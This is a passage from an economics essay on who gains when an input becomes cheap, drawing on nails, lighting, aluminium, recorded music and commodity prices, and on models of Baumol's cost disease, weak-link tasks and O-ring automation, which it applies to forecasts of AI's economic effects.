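A more likely explanation is that the series stopped tracking the same kind of nail. Imports grew to about 70 per cent of American purchases by the 1980s, and the remaining American firms moved into specialized nails that sold for more. The official prices covered only American production, so builders buying ordinary nails may never have paid the higher prices. The real price of imported nails, screws and similar hardware fell by nearly 60 per cent between 1974 and 2018, though that series also came to cover a wider range of goods.

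Builders also care about the cost of driving the nail. Sichel estimated this cost for 2020, assuming a worker earns $25 an hour and drives six nails a minute with a hammer or 20 with a nail gun. He based those speeds on trying both tools himself. The table breaks down his totals.

| Cost per installed nail (cents) | Hammer | Nail gun |
|---|---|---|
| Nail | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Labour | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| Tools | less than 0.01 | 0.01 |
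| Total | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Nails for a nail gun cost twice as much as nails for a hammer because they come packed in strips, but the gun cuts the total cost of nailing by more than half. With a hammer, free nails would have cut that total by only a tenth. Once nails were this cheap, most of the cost was the worker's time, so a more expensive nail was worth buying if it saved enough of that time.

### How Nordhaus measured light

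People buy candles, oil or electricity for light, so the economist William Nordhaus set out to price the light itself. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 20 pounds of wood and measured its brightness with a light meter, then did the same with a Roman oil lamp filled with sesame oil. The wood lasted three hours, while an eggcup of oil burned all day and more brightly.

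The unit of light here is the lumen-hour. A lumen measures how much visible light a source gives off, and a candle gives off about 13 lumens, so burning one for an hour produces about 13 lumen-hours. The next table shows how much light 60 hours of work could buy, expressed as the time a modern bulb almost 100 times as bright as a candle would take to produce it. The candle figure is converted from the BBC's numbers.

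| Source of light | What 60 hours of work bought |
|---|---|
| Wood fire | 54 minutes |
| Tallow candles, 18th century | about 10 hours |
| Carbon-filament bulb, 1900 | 10 days |
| Tungsten bulb, 1920 | over 5 months |
| Electric bulb, 1990 | 10 years |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, early 1990s | 52 years |

The price of light in hours of work fell about 500,000-fold from the wood fire to the fluorescent bulb. Economists usually quote a smaller figure from Nordhaus, a fall of about 3,400-fold in the real price of light between 1800 and 1992. That figure is smaller because people already had candles and oil lamps by 1800.

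Ordinary price indexes miss most of the fall in the cost of light. They track the price of candles while people use candles, and later the price of gas or electricity. The usual method of joining two such series assumes that the old and new products were equally good value when buyers were switching. Sichel made the same assumption when he joined the series for cut nails and wire nails, where it probably caused little error. For light, it leaves out the largest gains, which came from switching sources. Human Progress' *lighting costs near nothing now* gives Nordhaus's figure for an early gas lamp as about 0.25 lumens per watt, compared with about 14 for an ordinary 60-watt bulb. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* attributes more of Britain's gain in lighting efficiency to switching between sources than to improving each one.

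Nordhaus finds in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* that conventional indexes overstate the growth in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. If the indexes are similarly wrong for other goods, general inflation was lower and real wages rose faster than the statistics suggest.

### How much more light people used

Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, compiled British prices and quantities for three centuries. In their data, the price of light fell about 3,200-fold between 1800 and 2000. This is close to Nordhaus's result, though they took many of their lamp efficiencies from him. Amounts in the table are in pounds at 2000 prices. The last two columns multiply their prices by their quantities and compare the result with income per person.

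| Year | Price per million lumen-hours | Lumen-hours per person | Spending per person | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | £14,500 | 1,300 | £19 | 0.9% |
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | £9 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | £34 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | £64 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | 3,100,000 | £56 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13,000,000 | £33 | 0.2% |

In 1800 the average person used as much light as one candle burning for 85 hours a year, or about a quarter of an hour a day. By 2000 the average had risen about 12,000-fold, to the equivalent of 114 candles burning day and night.

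The price of light fell by 97 per cent during the nineteenth century, but spending per person rose sevenfold. Light's share of income was about as high in 1950 as it had been two centuries earlier, and fell well below that level only afterwards, so cheaper light took well over a hundred years to free money for other things. The early figures are rough, and Fouquet and Pearson estimate that light's share was about 1 per cent of an average income before it doubled by around 1850.

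Demand for light also first became more elastic, then less. Fouquet and Pearson estimate a price elasticity of about 1.2 until the 1840s, 1.7 in the 1860s, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for most of the twentieth century. The early rise differs from Marshall's expectation that demand is most elastic when a good is expensive. They suggest that a little light only relieved the darkness, whereas enough of it let people work, study and meet at night. Access also mattered, because gas pipes were too expensive for many households until companies introduced coin-operated meters in the 1890s. From the 1860s, kerosene gave poorer families a lamp they could afford and carry around.

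Rising incomes account for part of the growth. A 10 per cent rise in income led people to use about 7 per cent more light early in the nineteenth century, and roughly a third more by the 1890s. These estimates should be treated with caution, because the method gave absurd results for income in the 1850s and 1860s, which Fouquet and Pearson left out. But the quantities support the general pattern. If the price and income elasticities had both been one, light per person would have risen less than 60-fold in the nineteenth century, when it actually rose about 230-fold, and about 500-fold in the twentieth, when it rose about 50-fold.

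### Aluminium and cheap electricity

Aluminium is one of the most common elements in the earth's crust, but until the 1880s the metal was a luxury. It binds so tightly to oxygen that chemists had to extract it with sodium, which was expensive. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found a cheaper way. They dissolved alumina, a powder refined from bauxite ore, in molten cryolite and passed an electric current through it, and the metal sank to the bottom.

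Hall's company sold aluminium for about $5 a pound in 1888 and for less than 80 cents in 1893. Jacks (2013) estimates in *From Boom to Bust* that the real price, with temporary swings removed, fell by about three-quarters between 1900 and 1950, and that by 2015 it was 90 per cent below its 1900 level.

The process takes a great deal of electricity, about 14,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne in a modern smelter. Companies therefore built smelters where power was cheap and shipped the ore to them. Hall's company moved to Niagara Falls in 1895, and Iceland, which has no bauxite, became a large exporter of aluminium because of its rivers and geothermal heat. The supply of bauxite did not hold back production, and its real price fell by 73 per cent between 1900 and 2015.

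Suppose a smelter beside a dam pays 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for power and another smelter pays 6 cents. The power for a tonne of metal costs $420 at the dam and $840 at the other site. If buyers need metal from both, the price has to cover the higher cost, which leaves an extra $420 a tonne at the dam. The dam's owner can take most of it by charging the smelter more, just as the owner of the shop beside the railway station could charge the baker more.

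For aluminium, the scarce complement is cheap electricity, which is upstream because producers have to buy it. For cloth, it was downstream for a time, when weavers gained from cheap yarn. Cheap electricity can also stop being scarce. China now makes more than half of the world's aluminium, largely with power from coal.

### Free copies and live music

A musician can sell both recordings and concert tickets. If fans treat these as complements, free recordings should raise demand for concerts. In June 1999 the file-swapping program Napster began letting anyone with an internet connection copy songs without paying. American record sales reached $14.6 billion that year and fell to about $7 billion by the mid-2010s.

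Economists disagreed about how much of the early decline was due to copying. Popular albums attract both buyers and downloaders, so comparing sales with downloads can hide any harm from copying. In *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales* (2007), Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf avoided this problem by using German school holidays, when more German teenagers were at home sharing files. This made downloading easier for Americans, regardless of an album's popularity. The estimated effect of downloading on American sales was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

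Julie Mortimer, Chris Nosko and Alan Sorensen reached a different result in their 2012 paper *Supply Responses to Digital Distribution*, which examined concerts as well as albums. They found that file-sharing reduced album sales but raised concert revenue for lesser-known artists, perhaps because more people had heard their music. The effect on concert revenue was negligible for the biggest stars.

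This makes it hard to attribute the boom in concert prices to free copying. In *The Economics of Real Superstars* (2005), Alan Krueger calculated that the average ticket price rose by 82 per cent between 1996 and 2003, while consumer prices rose by 17 per cent. The increase began before Napster, and a small number of stars took most of the money. Krueger suggested that copying might have raised prices in another way. Bands had once kept tickets cheap because concerts helped to sell records, and they had less reason to do so when records earned less. In that case, ticket prices would rise even if no more people wanted to go.

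Although recordings had become available for free, subscription services later persuaded millions of listeners to pay for convenient access. By 2023 American revenue from recorded music had passed $17 billion, which was still well below the 1999 peak after adjusting for inflation.

### Counting the goods that stayed expensive

Historians write about cloth, nails and light partly because these goods became so cheap. We can't use a list of such cases to estimate how often machines make a good cheap, because it tends to leave out mechanised goods that stayed expensive. A fairer test starts with goods chosen for some reason other than their fall in price.

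Jacks followed 40 commodities with at least $5 billion of production in 2011 and continuous price records back to 1900 or earlier. The table counts how many had a lower real price in 2015 than in 1900 and how many had a higher one, again after removing temporary swings.

| Group | Fell | Rose | Which rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and animal products | 18 | 2 | beef, lamb |
| Fuels | 0 | 3 | coal, natural gas, petroleum |
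| Industrial metals | 5 | 4 | chromium, manganese, steel, tin |
| Other minerals | 5 | 0 | none |
| Precious metals | 1 | 2 | gold, platinum |
| Total | 29 | 11 | |

Prices therefore often fell, but rarely by as much as in the famous cases. The median commodity lost about half its real price in 115 years. Only six commodities lost 80 per cent or more, as calico had, and only rubber and aluminium lost about 90 per cent, as nails had.

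When Jacks weights each commodity's price by the value of its production in 1975, however, the average real price rises by 23 per cent between 1900 and 2015. His later update with 42 commodities, *From boom to bust* (Jacks, 2024), puts the increase at 41 per cent by 2023. Most commodities became cheaper, but some of those that people spend most on became more expensive. Petroleum alone made up more than a third of the value of the original 40 commodities in 2011.

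Jacks's way of choosing commodities is also biased, because it excludes any good that became so cheap that the world's output was worth less than $5 billion. He thinks selection matters little to his results. Uranium, for example, would have added less than 0.1 per cent to the total value. But the 40 commodities on his list, which do not include salt, can't show how many once-valuable goods are missing because they became cheap.

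Whether minerals became cheaper also depends on the dates compared. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper in ten years, after inflation, and won. *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) reran the bet with Jacks's data and a separate series for tungsten. Simon would also have won a bet running from 1900 to 1999, but by 2024 only copper and nickel were cheaper than in 1900. *20th century U.S. mineral prices decline in constant dollars* (Sullivan and Sznopek, 2000) found a long decline in American mineral prices, but the period it studied ended when many commodities were unusually cheap.

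All these prices are corrected for inflation. Measured in hours of work, the rises would be much smaller. Petroleum rose the most, to about 4.4 times its 1900 price, but British income per person rose more than fivefold during the twentieth century in Fouquet and Pearson's figures, so an hour's pay in Britain probably bought at least as much oil at the end of the period as at the beginning. However, if consumer price indexes overstate inflation, as Nordhaus argued, the prices of nails and commodities fell by less than these figures suggest.

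Jacks separates commodities whose prices fall from those whose prices rise mainly by whether people grow them or take them out of the ground. Potter (2026) looked at more than a hundred commodities in *Do Commodities Get Cheaper Over Time?* and proposed a different test. In a passage quoted in (Roughly) Daily's *A commodity appears at first sight an extremely obvious, trivial thing*, he says prices tend to fall when production resembles manufacturing. In that kind of production, producers repeat a process they can steadily improve, can expand supply without much difficulty, and don't run out of good deposits.

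Industrial diamonds follow this path most closely. Their price fell by 99.9 per cent between 1900 and 2021, as factories learned to make them and stopped depending on mines. Oil is different because producers use up the easy deposits and have to move to more expensive ones. Farming came to resemble manufacturing when machines took over the harvest, which would explain why so many crops fell in price in Jacks's count. But farm prices have mostly risen since about 2000, and Potter sees a wider shift towards rising prices in recent decades.

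Potter names steel, cement and silicon as exceptions because factories make all three, yet none has become much cheaper over the period his data cover. Steel is an exception partly because the data begin after the Bessemer process, which made steel by blowing air through molten iron, had already cut the price sharply. The series for nails includes both an early fall in price, which lasted until about 1930, and a later rise along with the price of steel. A new process can make a good cheap once by removing most of its cost, after which its price follows that of the remaining inputs.

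Bricks have not become cheaper since the mid-nineteenth century, despite enormous improvements in the technology for making them, according to Marginal Revolution's *Brian Potter on what he has learned writing Construction Physics* (2025). By Potter's test, they should have become cheaper, because brickmaking is repetitive factory work. The test therefore describes a tendency and cannot predict the price of a particular good.

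## When does a cheap input raise the income of what is used with it?

A shirt sells for $10. The cloth in it costs $6 and the sewing costs $4, and every shirt needs the same amount of each. Better machines and competition between cloth makers then cut the price of the cloth to $1. The $5 saving can go to the people who sew shirts or to the people who buy them.

Suppose the town's sewing workers can make 100 shirts a day and nobody else knows how to sew. Buyers will still pay $10 each for those 100 shirts, so shirt makers bid against each other for workers until sewing costs $9 a shirt, and the workers get the whole $5 saving.

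Now suppose anyone can learn to sew, and plenty of people will do it for $4 a shirt. No sewer can charge more, so competition brings the price of a shirt down to $5 and buyers get the whole saving.

Most trades are in between. Suppose buyers take ten more shirts a day for every dollar off the price, and every extra dollar of pay per shirt attracts enough new sewers to make ten more a day. Sewers then earn $6.50 a shirt and the shirt sells for $7.50, because at those prices sewers make the 125 shirts a day that buyers want. The table assumes the same buyers in every row.

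| | Price of a shirt | Pay for sewing it | Shirts a day | Pay of all sewers together | Cloth's share of spending on shirts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | $10 | $4 | 100 | $400 | 60% |
| Fixed number of sewers | $10 | $9 | 100 | $900 | 10% |
| Some new sewers | $7.50 | $6.50 | 125 | $812.50 | 13% |
| Anyone can sew | $5 | $4 | 150 | $600 | 20% |

Cloth's share of spending falls steeply in every case, so a falling share does not show who gained. In the last row, sewers as a group earn 50% more than before, but they also do 50% more work at the same rate of pay.

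We can work out the split for other cases. Let d be the number of extra shirts people buy for each dollar off the price, and s the number of extra shirts sewers make for each dollar added to their pay. If pay rises by x dollars, the price falls by 5 − x. Extra purchases must equal extra output, so

d × (5 − x) = s × x, which gives x ÷ 5 = d ÷ (d + s)

With d and s both at 10, sewers keep half of the saving. If s were 30, they would keep a quarter. s usually grows as people have time to learn a trade, so the workers' share shrinks. This helps explain why the weaving margin rose and then fell.

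Demand matters as much as entry. If buyers don't buy more shirts when the price falls, d is zero and no extra sewing is needed, so the sewers gain nothing even if new sewers are slow to arrive.

### When one input can replace another

The shirt makers in this example can't use extra cloth to save on sewing, but real producers usually have some choice. When cloth is cheap, for instance, a cutter can work faster and waste more of it. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how much producers substitute cloth for labour as their relative price changes. If cloth gets one per cent cheaper relative to labour, producers use σ per cent more cloth for each hour of labour.

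When σ is the same at all prices, the cheap input's share of total cost is

a^σ p^(1−σ) ÷ [a^σ p^(1−σ) + (1−a)^σ w^(1−σ)]

Here p is the price of the cheap input and w is the price of the other input, such as an hour of labour. The weight of the cheap input in production is a, a number between 0 and 1. In the next table, a is 0.5 and w is 1, so each input initially accounts for half of the cost.

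| Price of the cheap input | σ = 0 (fixed proportions) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 24% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9% | 50% | 99% |

In the bottom row the input costs a hundredth of what it did. If σ is 0.5, producers use ten times as much of it per hour of labour, so they spend 10 cents on it for every dollar of wages. If σ is 1, they use 100 times as much and spend a dollar. If σ is 2, they use 10,000 times as much and spend $100.

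Labour's share of cost is a poor guide to what an hour's pay can buy. With pay fixed at 1, a worker in this example can buy 3.3 times as much of the product as before if σ is 0.5, and labour's share of the cost ends up at 91 per cent. If σ is 1, the worker can buy ten times as much, and labour's share is 50 per cent. If σ is 2, the worker can buy about 50 times as much, and labour's share is 1 per cent. The product gets cheapest where producers can most easily replace labour with the cheap input, which is also where they need the fewest workers per unit.

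Whether the trade needs fewer workers in total depends on how much more of the product people buy. Suppose wages stay the same, and let ε be the price elasticity of demand for the product. When the cheap input's price falls by one per cent,

change in hours worked (per cent) = cheap input's share of cost × (ε − σ)

If σ is 0.5 and ε is 1, the hundredfold fall in price raises the hours worked by 82 per cent. If ε is only 0.2, hours fall by 30 per cent, even though the two inputs are hard to substitute for each other. According to Bessen, the price elasticity of demand for cotton cloth in America was close to zero by 1995.

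The claim that income moves to the scarce input therefore assumes that producers can't easily replace it with more of the cheap input, that buyers will take a good deal more of the product when it gets cheaper, and that new suppliers of the scarce input are slow to arrive. It also assumes that the cheap input's makers compete, because otherwise they will keep the saving themselves.

### Baumol's cost disease

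The economist William Baumol applied similar reasoning to whole industries in 1967. If 110 people can each make one chair or give one haircut a day, and they want equal numbers of both, 55 make chairs and 55 cut hair. If machines then let each chair maker produce ten chairs a day, while a haircut takes as long as before, ten people make 100 chairs and the other 100 give 100 haircuts.

Suppose a haircut and a chair cost the same, and then automation lets each worker make ten times as many chairs. A haircut will come to cost as much as ten chairs, because barbers who earned less than chair makers would leave to make chairs. If people still buy one chair for every haircut, chairs fall from half of total spending to 9 per cent. This is Baumol's cost disease, in which the price of a service rises relative to other things although the service itself has not changed.

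Output of both goods rises by only 82 per cent, even though chair makers became ten times as productive. If chairs needed no labour, output would only double, since 110 people can't give more than 110 haircuts. Barbers and the remaining chair makers are all 82 per cent better off. Barbers need the higher pay to stay in their trade now that other work pays more, so it is not a scarcity rent.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built a model with tasks in place of industries. Machines do some of the tasks, people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. If β is the fraction of tasks that machines do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, then

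capital's income ÷ labour's income = [β ÷ (1 − β)]^(1/σ) × (K ÷ L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, but building more machines for the same tasks lowers it because the machines' output becomes cheap. Suppose σ is 0.5, machines do half the tasks, and there are two units of capital for each worker. Capital then receives a third of all income. Doubling the capital cuts this share to a fifth, and machines would have to do about 59 per cent of the tasks to bring it back to a third.

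In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Workers end up with almost no tasks but still receive about two-thirds of income, because those few tasks are essential and everything else has become cheap. This result holds only if automation is the sole form of technical progress and does not go too fast. If it goes too fast, capital's share can approach 100 per cent. And if machines can do every essential task, labour's share falls towards zero, as in the model in Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025).

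### How much is one free task worth?

Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti call tasks that limit output in this way "weak links". In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks should be lower than these estimates, because the studies also count the switching of tasks from people to machines.

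Their other evidence is the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7 per cent to 4.3 per cent during the internet boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though computing power has grown enormously. An elasticity below one would produce such a fall.

But an elasticity of 0.3 would have produced a much larger fall if nothing else had changed. Suppose computing became 100 times cheaper relative to other inputs after 2000, though the true fall in price was probably larger. Under the cost-share formula, the share would then have dropped from 4.3 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Either computers took over many new tasks as they got cheaper, as the model of Aghion and colleagues allows, or the elasticity is much closer to one. Without new tasks, the elasticity would have to be about 0.9 to explain the actual fall.

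The elasticity makes a great difference to what a free task is worth. If tasks that make up a share s of total cost become free and unlimited, and every other task keeps the workers and machines it already has, output is multiplied by

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

| Share of cost that becomes free | Rise in output if σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 4.6% | 11% |
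| 50% | 19% | 35% | 100% |
| 90% | 78% | 168% | 900% |

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) puts spending on software at about 2 per cent of the American economy. With the elasticities in the table, free and unlimited software would raise output by at most 2 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.9, it would raise output by about 20 per cent. The post also reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 per cent. The formula gives the same result with an elasticity of 0.2.

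The formula leaves out what the replaced workers do next. In an economy where people do all the work and can move freely between tasks, making half of the tasks free would let twice as many people work on each of the others. With the same elasticity of 0.2, output would then rise by 138 per cent. A former accountant can't quickly become a nurse or a plumber, so the true gain would presumably be between the two figures, and it would grow as people retrained.

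Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Automation has still contributed much to growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had been confined to the tasks they did in 1950, American businesses would have lost 87 per cent of their growth in multifactor productivity between then and 2023. Most of the benefit came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve faster. The figure is rough, partly because they relied on ChatGPT to research how many tasks had been automated.

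In their simulations of the future, American growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth keeps accelerating until income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, but only when machines take over the last weak links.

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to how seriously each group takes these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that growth will be much faster than Jones and Tonetti expect, at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation to happen earlier than they are willing to imagine. One can accept Jones and Tonetti's account of weak links and still disagree with them about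 how long the remaining links will last.

### The O-ring model

In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold. The shuttle would have been lost even if everything else on it had worked perfectly. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after the seals. In his model, a product needs many steps, and its value depends on the quality of all of them multiplied together.

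Suppose making a product takes ten steps, and a mistake in any one of them ruins it. If workers get each step right 95 per cent of the time, 60 per cent of the products are good. If they get each step right 99 per cent of the time, 90 per cent are good, so the output of good products rises by half.

Improving some steps also makes the others more valuable. Raising the tenth step's success rate from 90 per cent to 100 saves about six products in every hundred if the other nine steps each go right 95 per cent of the time, and about nine if they each go right 99 per cent of the time. David Autor, an economist at MIT, applied this to automation in a 2015 passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes, arguing that when machines make some steps cheaper, faster or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

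In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) added the worker's time to the model. A worker divides the working day among several tasks and does each one better with more time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others.

Suppose a worker splits eight hours equally among four tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and two hours gives a quality of 1. Output is the product of the four qualities, so it is also 1. If a machine does one of the tasks at the same quality, the worker has two hours and 40 minutes for each of the others. Their quality rises to 1.33 and output rises to 2.37. Even a machine that did the task half as well would raise output to 1.19.

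In general, if machines do k of n tasks at quality θ, and a worker with h hours achieves a quality of a for each hour on a task, output is

θ^k × [a × h ÷ (n − k)]^(n − k)

The next table shows the results of this formula for the worker with four tasks, if machines cost nothing and the firm automates whichever number of tasks gives the highest output.

| Quality of the machines' work | Output with the worker | Output of machines alone | What the worker adds |
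|---|---|---|---|
| no machines | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

As the machines improve, the worker adds more, up to 27 times as much as at the start. The gain then disappears quickly. At a quality of 4, a machine does any task as well as a person who spends the whole day on it, so the firm no longer needs the worker.

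The numbers are so large because, in the model, quality rises in proportion to the time spent on the work. In most jobs quality would level off, since a lawyer who spends four times as long on a contract doesn't make it four times as good. The worker's value would then rise less, and machines would catch up sooner.

Automation in this model also tends to come in lumps, because automating one task changes the gain from automating the next. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar result by a different route. There, the gain from automating a step depends on whether AI can also do the neighbouring steps, so much of the gain arrives only when AI is good enough to do several steps in a row.

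The number of tasks in a job matters too. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas compares a management consultant, who does seven or eight different things, with a long-haul truck driver, who mainly drives. A firm that automates one of the consultant's tasks still needs a consultant, whereas a firm that automates driving saves the driver's whole wage and so has a much stronger reason to pay for the technology. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers than consultants, although consultants score higher on standard measures of exposure to AI.

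### Who can do the work that remains?

A firm would pay a worker no more than the value the worker adds, and it may be able to pay less. If many people can do the remaining tasks, they will compete for the job as the sewers did. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans also warns that wages become harder to predict once a firm could credibly automate the whole job. The firm can then do without the worker more easily, even though the worker may be contributing more than ever.

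*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two American office jobs that computers changed over the same period. Accounting software took over routine bookkeeping and left clerks with problems that required more expertise. Inventory systems instead took over the harder parts of stock control, so more people could do the work that remained.

| | Change in wage | Change in number of jobs | Change in total pay |
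|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | +39% | −32% | −5% |
| Inventory clerks | −13% | +175% | +139% |

The last column, total pay, is the product of the other two. Each inventory clerk earned less than before, while the accounting clerks who kept their jobs earned much more. Total pay alone would suggest that inventory clerks had done far better.

Accounting clerks' average wage may have risen partly because the less skilled ones left, in which case those who stayed gained less than 39 per cent. Other changes, such as the growth of warehouses, could also have affected both jobs. Even so, the comparison shows why it matters which tasks a machine takes, since removing the easy ones can make a job harder to enter and removing the difficult ones can make it easier.

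### What people buy as they get richer

When a good becomes cheap, people can also spend the savings on things that nobody uses with it. In 1857 the German statistician Ernst Engel published evidence that poorer families spend a larger share of their budgets on food, a pattern economists call Engel's law.

Suppose a family spends 40 per cent of its income on food and its income elasticity of demand for food is 0.5. If its income doubles and prices stay the same, it spends 41 per cent more on food. Food's share of the budget falls to 28 per cent, and the family spends 2.4 times as much on everything else. Relative prices have not changed, so this shift does not depend on Baumol's cost disease. As Imas points out, as people got richer, they would spend a growing share of their income on some services even if machines improved equally fast in every industry.

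How much spending shifts to other things depends on how much people spent on the good before it became cheap. A good that takes 2 per cent of a budget can release at most 2 per cent, even if it becomes free. Cheap food released far more because people had spent so much of their income on food.

Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, tried to separate the effect of rising incomes from that of changing prices. They studied how economies moved from farming to manufacturing and then to services. In a simplified form, their equation for any two sectors, such as services and farming, is

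ln(spending on services ÷ spending on food) = constant + (1 − σ) × ln(price of services ÷ price of food) + g × ln(real income)

Without its last term, this is the cost-share formula in logarithms, with services and food in place of two inputs. The last term adds the effect of income. If g is above zero, people spend relatively more on services as they get richer, even when prices do not change.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and g is 0.75, and that over several decades services become twice as expensive relative to food while real income rises fourfold. The price change multiplies the spending ratio by 1.41 and the income growth multiplies it by 2.83, so together they raise it fourfold. In logarithms, income accounts for 75 per cent of the change.

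To estimate the real values, Comin and his co-authors used household surveys from the United States and India, along with national figures for 39 countries since the Second World War. The surveys are useful because rich and poor families in the same country pay broadly similar prices, so differences in what they buy mostly reflect income. The national figures show how spending and employment changed as prices and incomes moved.

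The 2017 version of *Structural Change With Long-Run Income and Price Effects* attributes over 75 per cent of the observed patterns to income. The published version of 2021 says only that income explains "the bulk" of the change within countries. Other researchers give prices more weight. According to *Economic Geography and Structural Change* (2024), several studies of the postwar United States find that both income and prices mattered, though another finds that income dominated the move out of farming between 1800 and 1950. The estimates depend partly on how researchers divide up the economy and what form of demand they assume.

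Bessen objects to income-based explanations of demand for both steel and cotton. Between 1860 and 2011, American income per person rose 17-fold, but output per hour in steel making rose more than 100-fold and the price of steel fell by a similar proportion. He also notes that Americans began to buy far more cloth, steel and cars soon after the power loom arrived in 1814, the Bessemer process in 1856 and Ford's assembly line in 1913. If rising income had been the main cause, each industry should have taken off when people had enough of earlier goods, whether or not its production methods had just improved.

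This is a strong objection to explaining a single industry's history by income alone, but a weaker one to an estimate for whole sectors, because the price of all manufactured goods relative to services changes much less than the price of steel or cotton cloth does.

The two sides also mean different things by a price effect. In Bessen's basic model, people weigh the cost of cloth against their own time, so halving the price of cloth has the same effect on how much they buy as doubling their wages. If machines halved the hours of work needed to buy every good and service, Bessen would count the result as a fall in prices, while Comin and his co-authors would count it as a rise in income, because no good had become cheaper relative to the others. Their 75 per cent therefore includes much of what buyers gained from cheaper production, and it does not show that machines played a small part.

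Using the estimate to predict the effects of AI also requires assuming that the effect of income never fades. Comin and colleagues build this assumption into their model, so g is the same for a poor country as for one far richer than any today. Their data can test it only over the range of incomes that countries and households have already reached.

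## Which firms keep the profit when an input becomes cheap?

The bakery beside the railway station paid its landlord a scarcity rent of $2,000 a month. If the baker had owned the building, the bakery's accounts would have shown $2,000 more profit a month. But the baker could have closed the bakery, rented the shop to a rival and collected the same money, so the extra $2,000 would have come from the site, not from baking.

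Buying the building would not have helped the baker once everyone knew what it was worth. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, an extra $24,000 a year adds $480,000 to its price, and a baker who paid that would earn only the ordinary 5 per cent on it. The seller would get the gain, just as the former owners of the salt works took much of the profit that the Salt Union expected.

A firm can profit from a scarce complement to the cheap input if it bought the complement before others saw its value, or if it built something rivals cannot copy. The profit lasts only as long as rivals can't enter. Cotton spinners, for example, earned ordinary returns soon after Arkwright lost his patents.

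### What keeps rivals out

Patents sometimes let an inventor keep the profit. Universal Oil Products developed refining processes and licensed them to other companies, so it did not need refineries of its own. Teece explains in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* that companies can enforce patents on such processes fairly easily, and that refiners also need a catalyst they cannot work out how to make. He considers protection this strong unusual, since rivals can design around many patents at modest cost.

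Scale may protect a firm if large producers have lower costs. *Who profits from innovation in global value chains?*, by Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden, compares the 2005 operating margins of companies that supplied parts for Apple's iPod and a Hewlett-Packard notebook computer. Operating margin is the percentage of sales left after materials, wages, research and other running costs. Samsung, the largest maker of memory chips, had a margin of 9.4 per cent, while two smaller makers, Elpida and Spansion, had margins of 0.1 and minus 14.2 per cent. But Hynix, also smaller than Samsung, earned 24.9 per cent, and Samsung's figure includes household appliances, so scale was not the only influence.

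Control of a standard is harder to overcome. People buy Microsoft's Windows partly because so many programs run on it, and programmers write for Windows because so many people have it. A rival would need a good operating system and thousands of programs to go with it.

Reputation helped IBM when it introduced its personal computer (PC) in 1981. The machine was technically ordinary, but outside programmers expected IBM's name to make it the standard, so they were willing to write software for it. By mid-1983 IBM counted at least 3,000 hardware and software products for the PC.

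The owner of a good site has an advantage only while customers care where the business is. A restaurant on a busy street gets more customers than one on a back street. *Symmetry and the Sixth Force* (Brandenburger and Nalebuff, 2024) discusses how delivery apps weaken this advantage, because people ordering from home can choose either restaurant. If the restaurant on the busy street rents its premises, the landlord will probably bear much of the loss eventually.

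### Four business versions of the argument

Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, argued that when imitation is easy, the profits from an innovation may go to the owners of certain complementary assets instead of the innovator. These are assets a firm needs to bring an invention to market, such as factories, sales forces and repair shops. Specialized assets are more valuable because others cannot quickly buy or build them, whereas ordinary equipment for making running shoes is easy to get and so earns little extra. Specialized assets matter most once an industry has settled on a standard design and firms compete on price.

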